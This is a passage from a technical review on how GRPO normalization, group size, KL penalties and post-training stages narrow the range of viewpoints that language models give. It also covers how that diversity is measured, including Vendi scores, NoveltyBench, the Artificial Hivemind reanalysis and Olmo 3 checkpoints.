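Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without including a given rare answer. If τ is the probability of the rare answer and μ is the total probability of acceptable answers, including the rare one, then

$$P = (1-\tau)^K - (\mu-\tau)^K - (1-\mu)^K$$

The first term is the chance that none of the K responses contains the rare answer. The other two remove the groups in which every response is acceptable or every response is bad, since identical scores produce no update. With the numbers from the example, the formula gives these results:

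| Group size | Group includes the rare view | Group updates the policy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 41% |
| 4 | 8% | 70% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 16 | 28% | 72% |
| 32 | 48% | 52% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |

With scores of 0 and 1, groups of eight do the most harm to a rare view. Very small groups do little harm because many of them produce no update, and large groups do little because they usually include the view. When a reward model gives finely graded scores on a subjective task, exact ties are rare, so almost every group changes the policy and very small groups no longer protect a rare view. The chance of an update that misses the view then falls steadily with group size, from 96 percent with two responses to 27 percent with 64.

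Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but intermediate group sizes concentrated it on the fewest answers. On a mathematics test and an instruction-following test, language models they trained with groups of eight did better on a single attempt than those trained with groups of two, but were less likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The results support the sampling mechanism, but they don't show how large its effect is on contested questions, because these tasks have checkable answers.

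One answer can also come to dominate by chance, even when several start out equally common. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty on a toy policy with three correct answers. All three started out equally likely, but one happened to appear more often in the early groups, got more reinforcement and eventually dominated. The dominant answer could differ between runs. Once an answer's probability falls far below 1/K, most groups don't include it, so it is unlikely to recover.

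*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this process to genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a small population by luck. The random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so they would be about a third as large in groups of 64 as in groups of eight. The drift stops if every answer in a group gets exactly the same score, but continues if the judge gives slightly different scores to equally good answers.

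### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's normalization determines how much such slight differences matter. Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.2 out of ten, a spread that may be only noise. On another prompt, the scores are 3, 4, 3 and 5.

| | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close scores | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.075 | 0.083 |
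| Advantages | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.51 | | |
| Wider scores | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.83 |
| Advantages | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.51 | | |

The reward gaps in the second group are ten times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. GRPO pushes the policy as hard toward an answer that leads by a tenth of a point as toward one that leads by a whole point.

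Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an *illusory advantage*. In image generation, reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, and they show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of those scores. In their experiments, scores kept rising while the images became worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colors and another to an unnaturally dark style.

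Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Expand and Prune*, also found that scores clustered in groups of 24 images, but they emphasize a different consequence: images close to the average have almost no effect on training. The two observations are compatible. If 23 images score 7.0 and one scores higher, the outlier gets an advantage of +4.8 and each of the others gets −0.2, whether the outlier scores 7.1 or 9.

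Wang and colleagues avoid depending on such small gaps by replacing each score with a win rate, the share of the other images in the group that an image beats in direct comparisons. This helps if a model compares images more reliably than it scores them, but it doesn't restore information about how strong a preference is. Any four images in a strict order of preference get win rates of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, whether the differences between them are obvious or barely visible.

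With text, the same problem arises when a reward model's scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as a response's real quality plus random error. If the responses are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores comes from error, and the normalization enlarges it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the resulting noise in the updates. For a fixed amount of noise in the training signal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. Updates are therefore least reliable on prompts where many different answers are about equally good, which is common in subjective tasks.

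If the scores depend on chance, the normalization can even change which answer training favors. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, one of 90 percent and one of 99 percent. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the event happens, the 99 percent forecast scores about 0.1 higher than the other. If it doesn't, that forecast scores 2.3 lower, so the 90 percent forecast has the higher average reward. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the higher score into +1 and the lower into −1, regardless of the gap between them. The 99 percent forecast scores higher four times out of five, so training reinforces it.

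*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this bias pushes policies toward overconfident predictions and largely disappears without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested the effect by training the model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast real events, with and without the normalization. The model trained with normalization gave probabilities that were too extreme, but it identified the most likely outcome about as often as the model trained without it.

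Scoring each group according to one randomly chosen user, in order to represent disagreement, could have a similar effect. In the Pell Grant example, normalizing in groups of two would give the majority's slight preference the same weight as the minority's strong one. The answer without the grant would win 80 percent of the time, so training would favor it even though mentioning the grant is better on average.

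### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun calculate where these pressures come into balance. They look for *stationary* policies, ones that GRPO's objective gives no reason to change. For every response with a probability above zero, such a policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \bar{A}(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\bar{A}(y)$ is the average advantage that response *y* would get if the rest of its group came from the same policy. RLHF's target multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward, while GRPO's multiplies it by a different function, whose input depends on the policy's other responses.

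With a group of two, each response's advantage is +1 if it has the higher score, −1 if it has the lower one and 0 for a tie. Suppose a reward model always scores framing A above framing B. As A becomes more common, it is more often paired with another A, which gives it an advantage of 0. A's share of responses stops growing when A is paired with B so rarely that its average advantage no longer outweighs the KL penalty. If the two framings start out equally common and the KL coefficient β is 0.04, this happens when A reaches 98 percent.

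As groups grow very large, their mean and standard deviation approach those of the policy. The balance then lies even closer to complete collapse, at 99.96 percent for the same β. Vojnovic and Yun explain this by treating the normalization as a change to the KL weight, from β to βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. As one answer takes over, σ falls and the penalty weakens. In the example with a gap of 0.20, σ starts at 0.1, which makes the effective weight 0.004 instead of 0.04. By the time A reaches 99 percent, the effective weight has fallen to about 0.0008.

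Neither result depends on the size of the reward gap. This is the largest difference from RLHF, as the target share of framing A at β = 0.04 shows:

| Reward gap between A and B | RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| 0.02 | 62.2% | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| 0.002 | 51.2% | 98.0% | 99.96% |

With a gap of 0.20, the two methods give nearly the same result, because β is small enough that RLHF also puts almost all the probability on A. With a gap of 0.002, which is probably meaningless, RLHF leaves the framings nearly even, while GRPO nearly eliminates one of them. The effect is weaker when the outcome of each comparison is uncertain. If A beat B in only 55 percent of comparisons, as it might with a different annotator for each pair, A's share would settle at about 84 percent for groups of two. A reward model ranks the same two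 answers the same way every time, so an answer that only a slight majority prefers can win every comparison.

GRPO leaves more probability on a clearly lower-scoring answer than RLHF does, because its KL penalty has a different form. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for stationary policies, the penalty acts like KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π), which reverses the order of the distributions in RLHF's penalty. It becomes very large when a policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. With a gap of 0.20 and β at 0.001, RLHF's target would give framing B a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, while GRPO with groups of two would leave it at 0.05 percent. But GRPO estimates the penalty from the responses it samples, and an answer that rare would appear in only about one in 250 groups of eight. In a real run, the answer could go a long time without the protection that the formula gives it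 on average.

Larger groups therefore have opposite effects in the two calculations. They are more likely to include a rare view, which helps preserve it if it scores as high as the others. If it scores even slightly lower, larger groups reduce its share of the answers more than smaller groups do.

All of these results describe where training would end up, and their derivations simplify how it gets there. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, which limits each training step but has no effect once the policy stops changing. They also treat each prompt separately, assume the policy can produce any mix of answers, and consider only answers that have some probability under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise describe the result of perfect optimization. A run that stops early may keep much more variety than its target distribution has, and a model that generalizes across prompts may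 lose variety on questions not seen in training.

### Dropping the normalization or strengthening the penalty

Developers can subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this change as the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The close scores in the earlier example would then give advantages of −0.075, 0.025, −0.075 and 0.125, a tenth of those from the wider scores. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtraction alone makes the expected reward term match RLHF's, apart from a constant factor of 1 − 1/K. If the developer also changes the KL penalty to the usual order, the full exponential formula applies again.

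*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports the most relevant test. Removing the normalization improved both the quality and diversity of responses on tasks without checkable answers, which were scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model, but it made little difference on tasks with sparse, noise-free rewards. This is what we would expect if the normalization causes harm by amplifying noise.

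Dropping the normalization has drawbacks, however. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the normalization, none of the models' answers had the required format, compared with 76 percent under standard GRPO. Dropping it may also have a smaller effect than the formulas suggest. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that AdamW, a widely used algorithm for updating parameters, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would change little. Dropping the normalization can still change the balance between prompts in the same batch, so that those with real differences in score count for more than those with near ties. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found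 that when the reward includes a bonus for differing from the group, the normalization also shifts the final mix of answers in ways that vary irregularly with group size.

Even without the normalization, a small β still turns modest reward gaps into large differences in probability, and a group of eight answers still misses a view with 2 percent probability 85 percent of the time. A stronger KL penalty addresses the first problem, since at β = 1 the RLHF target keeps framing A at 55 percent. It also limits drift, because it pulls equally rewarded answers back toward their original ratio when chance moves them away. But it also preserves bad answers. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a higher β improved coverage of the good answers but left more probability on the poor ones.

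With standard GRPO, keeping framing A at 55 percent would take a penalty coefficient β of about 5 with groups of two and about 10 with very large groups, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. If the reference model already gives one of two equally rewarded views nine times as often as the other, no value of β can even them out. That would require a different reward, so GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the group.

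## How the range of answers is measured

Formulas treat the probability of each view as known, but a researcher studying a trained model has only its responses. The researcher must first decide when two responses count as the same answer, and that decision can determine whether training appears to have narrowed the model's range of answers at all.

Suppose a model answers the question about banning private cars from a city centre ten times. Eight answers support a ban with exemptions, one supports a total ban, and one opposes any ban. The wording and examples differ every time. If $p_s$ is the share of answers that take stance *s*, the effective number of stances is the exponential of the entropy:

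$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s\Big)$$

Stance shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9, compared with 3 for three equally common stances and 1 for a single stance. By this measure, the ten answers are slightly less varied than an even split between two stances, although they look varied on the page.

### Wording and embeddings

The simplest measures compare wording. *Distinct-n* divides the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set of responses by the total number. The sentences "The city should ban cars from the centre" and "The city should not ban cars from the centre" contain 15 two-word sequences, of which 9 are different, so they score 60 percent. Pairing the first sentence with "Keep private vehicles out of downtown" gives 100 percent, even though those two sentences agree. The ten answers in the example would score high for the same reason.

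*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that wording-based measures do poorly at detecting differences in content. Measures that use neural networks did better, but people were substantially better than any automatic measure. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that the accuracy of wording-based measures fell below 40 percent in some tests on low-quality text, while content-based measures stayed accurate.

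The usual content-based measure is the mean pairwise distance, which is the distance between the sentence embeddings of two responses, averaged over all pairs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

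*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) shows that the mean distance between responses becomes less informative as variety grows. If unrelated views are at distance 1 and identical ones at 0, a large sample with two equally common views has a mean distance of 0.5. Four views give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so the second doubling adds only half as much as the first. The mean also doesn't show how the responses are distributed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one dominant idea with a few rare alternatives can have the same mean as a set of mild rephrasings.

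Format can distort the comparison too, since a list and an essay differ even when they make the same points. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) therefore extracts opinions before computing embeddings. A language model picks out every statement in each response that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts, procedural advice and phrases such as "I agree with your point". Human annotators checked 398 of the extracted statements and accepted 98.2 percent. Extraction removes much of the effect of format, but opposite opinions about the same ban may still have similar embeddings.

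### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng replace the average with an effective number, borrowing the idea from ecology, where it describes how many species a habitat contains once their relative abundance is taken into account. For *n* responses, they build a table *K* whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the similarity between responses *i* and *j*, with 1 for each response compared with itself. The Vendi score is

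$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These add up to one. When responses fall into separate groups of identical items, each non-zero eigenvalue is the share of responses in one group.

If similarity is 1 for answers with the same stance and 0 otherwise, the ten answers about cars have eigenvalues of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is again 1.9. If similarity measures shared wording and the answers share none, all ten eigenvalues are 0.1 and the score is 10. Friedman and Dieng present this flexibility as a strength, since users can specify the kind of diversity they care about. The flexibility also makes a Vendi score hard to interpret without knowing the similarity function.

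The score also depends on the number of responses. If an embedding gave every pair a similarity of 0.8, the score would be 2.4 for ten responses and 3.5 for fifty from the same model. Yao corrects for this by repeatedly drawing subsets of equal size and averaging their scores. In that study, models gave about 338 opinions per question by default and 204 when they had a detailed persona to play, so a raw count of categories would have mixed the difference in number with the difference in range. At equal sample sizes, the persona answers covered 13 to 61 percent more categories of opinion.

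The standard Vendi score also gives limited weight to rare views. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions with an adjustable *order*. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. Suppose training removes the one answer that opposes the ban, leaving nine answers for exemptions and one for a total ban:

| Order | Before (8, 1, 1) | After (9, 1) | Fall |
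|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 33% |
| 1 (standard) | 1.89 | 1.38 | 27% |
| Infinite | 1.25 | 1.11 | 11% |

The paper recommends measuring diversity with orders between 0.1 and 0.5, which suit a study of minority views. Low orders are also more sensitive to mistakes, because a single mislabelled answer can look like a rare view.

### Contradictions and counts

Other measures use a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The diversity score is the share of pairs that contradict each other. If the three stances on cars all exclude one another, 17 of the 45 pairs contradict, or 38 percent. This method detects when a "not" reverses an answer's meaning, which measures based on wording or embeddings can miss. But banning cars for cleaner air doesn't contradict banning them for quieter streets, so ten answers with ten different reasons for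 one policy would score zero. Even-handed answers are also hard to classify, because each one contains both sides.

Counting distinct answers doesn't require treating every difference as a conflict. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. The researchers wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. To automate the counting, they labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Its accuracy on the other 100 was 79 percent according to the main text and 71 percent according to the appendix. The counting program uses this classifier to compare each new response with one member of every existing group, and starts a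 new group if none matches.

A plain count ignores frequency. Splits of 8, 1, 1 and 4, 3, 3 both contain three stances, although their effective numbers are 1.9 and 3.0. It also rewards nonsense, so the benchmark has a second score that includes quality:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, taken from a reward model, and $d_i$ is 1 if the response differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The researchers assume that a user asks for another response with probability 0.8, so each weight $w_i$ is 0.8 times the one before it. If all ten answers about cars had a quality of 8 and a new stance appeared in the first, fourth and eighth, the utility would be 3.1. Ten different answers of the same quality would give 8.

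The two scores can rank models very differently. Of the 20 models tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.8. Gemma 2 with two billion parameters gave 5.7 distinct answers and had the highest utility, 4.6. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues also provide one of the few human comparisons. Eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. All eight worked or studied at one institution, so the general population would probably show more variety. The paper's definition of a useful difference deliberately excludes tone and style, so it would not detect a model that had lost its plain style but kept all its ideas.

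### Stances and public opinion

Counts and embeddings can treat two arguments for the same policy as different answers. Measuring viewpoints requires labeling each response's stance, then calculating the effective number from the share of responses that take each stance. Reliable labels are hard to get. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell opinions apart, using arguments from Kialo, a debate website that sorts short claims for and against a proposition. The researchers had GPT-4o expand each claim into five differently worded versions, combined several versions into a paragraph, and had language models count the separate opinions in it.

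The best model gave the exact number of opinions 36.2 percent of the time, and people did so 44.0 percent of the time. On the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5 percent of the answers were too high, because the models counted rewordings as new opinions. A training run that made a model better at varying its phrasing could therefore appear to have added viewpoints. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may count better. But people were exact less than half the time, which suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding where one opinion ends and the next begins.

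Identifying which side an argument takes is easier than identifying its exact claim. When models had to match a single expanded argument to its original claim, the most accurate model chose a claim on the correct side 95.0 percent of the time and the exact claim 85.4 percent of the time. Long, balanced answers would be harder to label. In paragraphs that mixed arguments from both sides, the best model identified the majority side in 76.4 percent of cases, compared with 85.6 percent for people. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 contained arguments that conceded a point before rebutting it.

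Labels also allow comparison with public opinion. Nie and colleagues describe two datasets built for this purpose. OpinionQA compares model answers with US surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA extends the comparison to other countries. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a ban with exemptions, 20 percent want a total ban and 30 percent want none, while the model's shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.30, so 30 percent of the model's answers would have to change stance to match the residents.

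The distance between a model's distribution of answers and that of surveyed residents measures representativeness, which training can improve while reducing variety. If the residents were split 80, 10 and 10 percent across three stances, a model that moved from equal shares to theirs would reduce the distance to zero, but its effective number of stances would fall from 3 to 1.9. The result also depends on which population the researchers survey, and many chatbot answers don't fit any single survey option.

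### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* measures the range of answers mainly by the similarity of their embeddings.

The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 queries 50 times. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability.

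In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a query was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and self-help. With min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61.2 percent of response pairs still scored above 0.8. Paraphrasing the queries also made little difference, with similarity averaging 0.82 among responses to one wording and 0.78 between responses to different wordings.

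The study's main illustration is a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, described as showing two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their September 2026 reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a two-dimensional plot of this kind captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings. They also applied clustering methods to the full embeddings and found many more than two groups. Their own sample doesn't fit two clusters either, since 80.5 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river and the rest formed a long tail of rarer comparisons.

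The same pattern appeared in 2,150 responses from 43 models that the original team had shared. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of these responses, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. The responses contained 144 different comparisons, but many of the rare ones came from one model that answered with long lists, and without that model there were 78. The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but one metaphor dominates even more than the plot suggests. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this example exaggerates how uniform models are in general.

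Their objection to the baseline matters more for other studies. Two responses to different queries usually share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any competent set of answers to one query will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was 0.70 for pairs identified with a language model's labels and 0.72 for pairs identified by clustering the embeddings, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different queries.

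| Pairs of responses to the same query | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, sampled with min-p (*Artificial Hivemind*) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by label | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by cluster | 61% | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 is thus weak evidence that two responses share an idea. The gap between the first row and the other two shows that some real repetition remains. But human answers would also include some pairs that share an idea, such as the river, one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The finding that the 50 most similar responses come from about eight models also lacks a human baseline. The number would be one if the models were fully distinct and about 22 if they were interchangeable, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 independent human writers.

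Later work supports the similarity measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, using a newer set of models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They dispute what the number means. They also dispute the original study's call for changes to training, because rewording the prompts raised measured diversity in their tests. The original team doesn't appear to have published a reply. *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges in its limitations section that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple and that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation. It also says that the study can't establish why the models converge. Comparing finished models cannot show whether reinforcement learning, earlier training or the subject matter made their answers alike.

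### Testing for a loss of viewpoints

To find out whether a GRPO run narrowed a model's viewpoints, a researcher would need to sample the model before and after the run, using the same contested questions and sampling settings. Fifty responses per question may be too few, because a view that appears in 2 percent of responses has a 36 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 50. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes about 150 responses. Top-p sampling can also hide rare views by excluding the unlikely words they begin with.

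Chance also makes two samples from an unchanged model look different. Yao split responses from a single condition into random halves and found that about 30 percent of the opinion clusters in one half had no close match in the other. A loss of 30 percent after training might therefore be just sampling noise. The loss between random halves of the "before" sample is a suitable null comparison for the loss of views after training. For embedding similarity, the relevant floor is the similarity between answers that take different stances on the same question.

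People should check at least a sample of the stance labels without knowing which version of the model wrote each answer. The labels need to record every view a response presents as well as its overall conclusion. Otherwise, a change from one-sided answers to balanced ones, as in Llama 2, would look like a simple loss of variety. Longer answers have room for more views, so reporting the number of views both per response and per thousand words would show whether a model presents more views only because it writes more.

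Bad answers have to be filtered out before models are compared on variety, because a weaker model can score well by giving bad answers. The reward model used in training is a poor filter, because it will tend to give low scores to the same answers that training removed. Independent human raters with differing views would be better, particularly if an answer could pass by satisfying some of them rather than by its average rating.

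The human baseline should come from many people answering once each. One person asked eight times which car to buy will probably give the same answer every time, as Zhang and colleagues note, whereas a population will name many cars. Such answers have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers and discarded the results because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

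## Which stages of training remove variety

Most chatbots go through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning, and either stage could remove variety. Comparing a base model with a finished one, as Lake and colleagues did with Llama 2, can't show how much variety each stage removed, because that requires measurements after each stage.

### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared response diversity before and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which predates GRPO. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained it with PPO, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries per post from each version. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording and by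 embedding distance. The two versions did not differ meaningfully in contradictions between summaries, as measured by a classifier.

RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model didn't have this effect on wording or embeddings, so the reward model alone can't explain it. Raising the KL weight lowered both the quality of the summaries and their diversity. According to the formula for the target distribution, a higher weight should preserve more variety, but a real run may not reach that target.

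On a second task, following general instructions, the RLHF and fine-tuned models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model for this task had less variety for RLHF to remove, because it had learned from the outputs of an OpenAI model instead of from human writing. The study has no measurements of the base model that could settle this.

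Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who built OpinionQA, and Durmus and colleagues (2024), who built GlobalOpinionQA, used surveys to study models' opinions during the same period. According to Nie and colleagues, both studies found that RLHF concentrates probability on a few answers. However, a model that nearly always picks the same survey option may still discuss several views when it writes freely.

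### One model family, stage by stage

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 with a checkpoint from every stage, which makes a fuller accounting possible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt. The versions belong to three lineages:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and RL.
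- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written reasoning. It then went through its own DPO and RL.
- RL-Zero is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to RL.

The main measure was the mean embedding distance between final answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

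| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss in both full lineages. It trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so a model whose examples all come from two similar teachers learns their narrow range. The conversational examples may have come from even fewer teachers, since Ettinger and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 alone wrote the answers to the chat prompts in Think's fine-tuning data. They also filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", so a small part of the narrowing was deliberate.

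Instruct's figure of −38 is a net result. Its training started from the Think model that had already lost 62 percent, and broader data restored some of the variety. This suggests that more varied examples help, although retraining a narrowed model may itself have an effect. DPO then removed much of the variety Instruct had regained, while Think had little left to remove. The two lineages ended at almost the same level.

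Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because the model reasons in writing before it answers. They made it skip the reasoning and concluded that diversity didn't recover on any task. That holds for contested questions, but their detailed results contradict it for summaries. On Reddit posts, the mean distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating human-written ones 13 percent of the time instead of 38 percent, which means that bad summaries may account for much of the recovered variety.

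### Contested topics

The task closest to the car-ban question used prompts from PRISM, a collection of value-related conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. The base model's mean distance on this task was 0.408. Think lost 78 percent of that diversity, more than its average loss across tasks.

| Lineage | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
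| Instruct | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

The Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both lineages but stayed between 4.2 and 4.6 in the RL-Zero models. Wording became more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences roughly tripling.

It's less clear whether the models lost viewpoints. On the study's contradiction measure, a score of 1 is neutral and a higher score means answers contradict each other more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues interpret Instruct's score as a loss of variety in stance, and say Think's contradictions could be real differences of opinion or incoherence. But all three scores are close to neutral, and the method pairs sentences by their position in each answer. In answers averaging about 700 words, many of these pairs will be about different points. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures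 can't identify which perspectives disappeared.

Some of the missing answers were surely bad. GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred the finished models' PRISM answers to the base model's more than 90 percent of the time.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones

On six tasks with checkable answers, the study separates real narrowing from the removal of errors by measuring diversity among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mean distance among all answers fell by 0.094 between the base model and the finished Instruct model. Among correct answers it fell by 0.061, or 65 percent as much. An estimated 65 percent of the drop is therefore real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

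| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with format rules) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
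| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The shares in the last column follow from the paper's detailed results. The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83 percent) and mathematics (57 to 64 percent), and only 38 percent for MBPP. The MBPP figure matches the share due to removing errors in the detailed results, so the paper may have swapped the two shares.

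Diversity among correct answers can be computed only for prompts with at least two correct answers. When the base model is poor at a task, its figure therefore comes from fewer and probably easier prompts. This weakness in the method matters most for HumanEval, where the base model rarely wrote a working program.

IFEval is the most like a subjective task, because many different responses can satisfy its rules. But those rules are about form, so a dull or confused essay with the right number of paragraphs counts as correct. Some of the "correct" answers that disappeared may therefore not be a loss, which makes IFEval's 91 percent weaker evidence that training removes acceptable answers.

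PRISM has no answer key, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't make the same split for contested questions. Lake and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent test, on Llama 2, and attributed most of the drop to quality control and merged answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that quality control and real narrowing both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

### Whether preference tuning is to blame

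Other studies disagree about which stage removes the most variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured diversity at each step of a controlled pipeline. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning have different effects depending on whether one measures the model's next-token probabilities or its complete outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite later work by Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO in story writing, and by Dang and colleagues (2025), who attribute the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning.

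The Olmo results suggest one way to reconcile these findings, which is that a stage can remove only the variety left by earlier stages. DPO appears to reduce variety in Instruct but hardly at all in Think. The early summarization experiment also fits this pattern, since its fine-tuned model had learned from many human writers, which left RLHF a lot of variety to remove.

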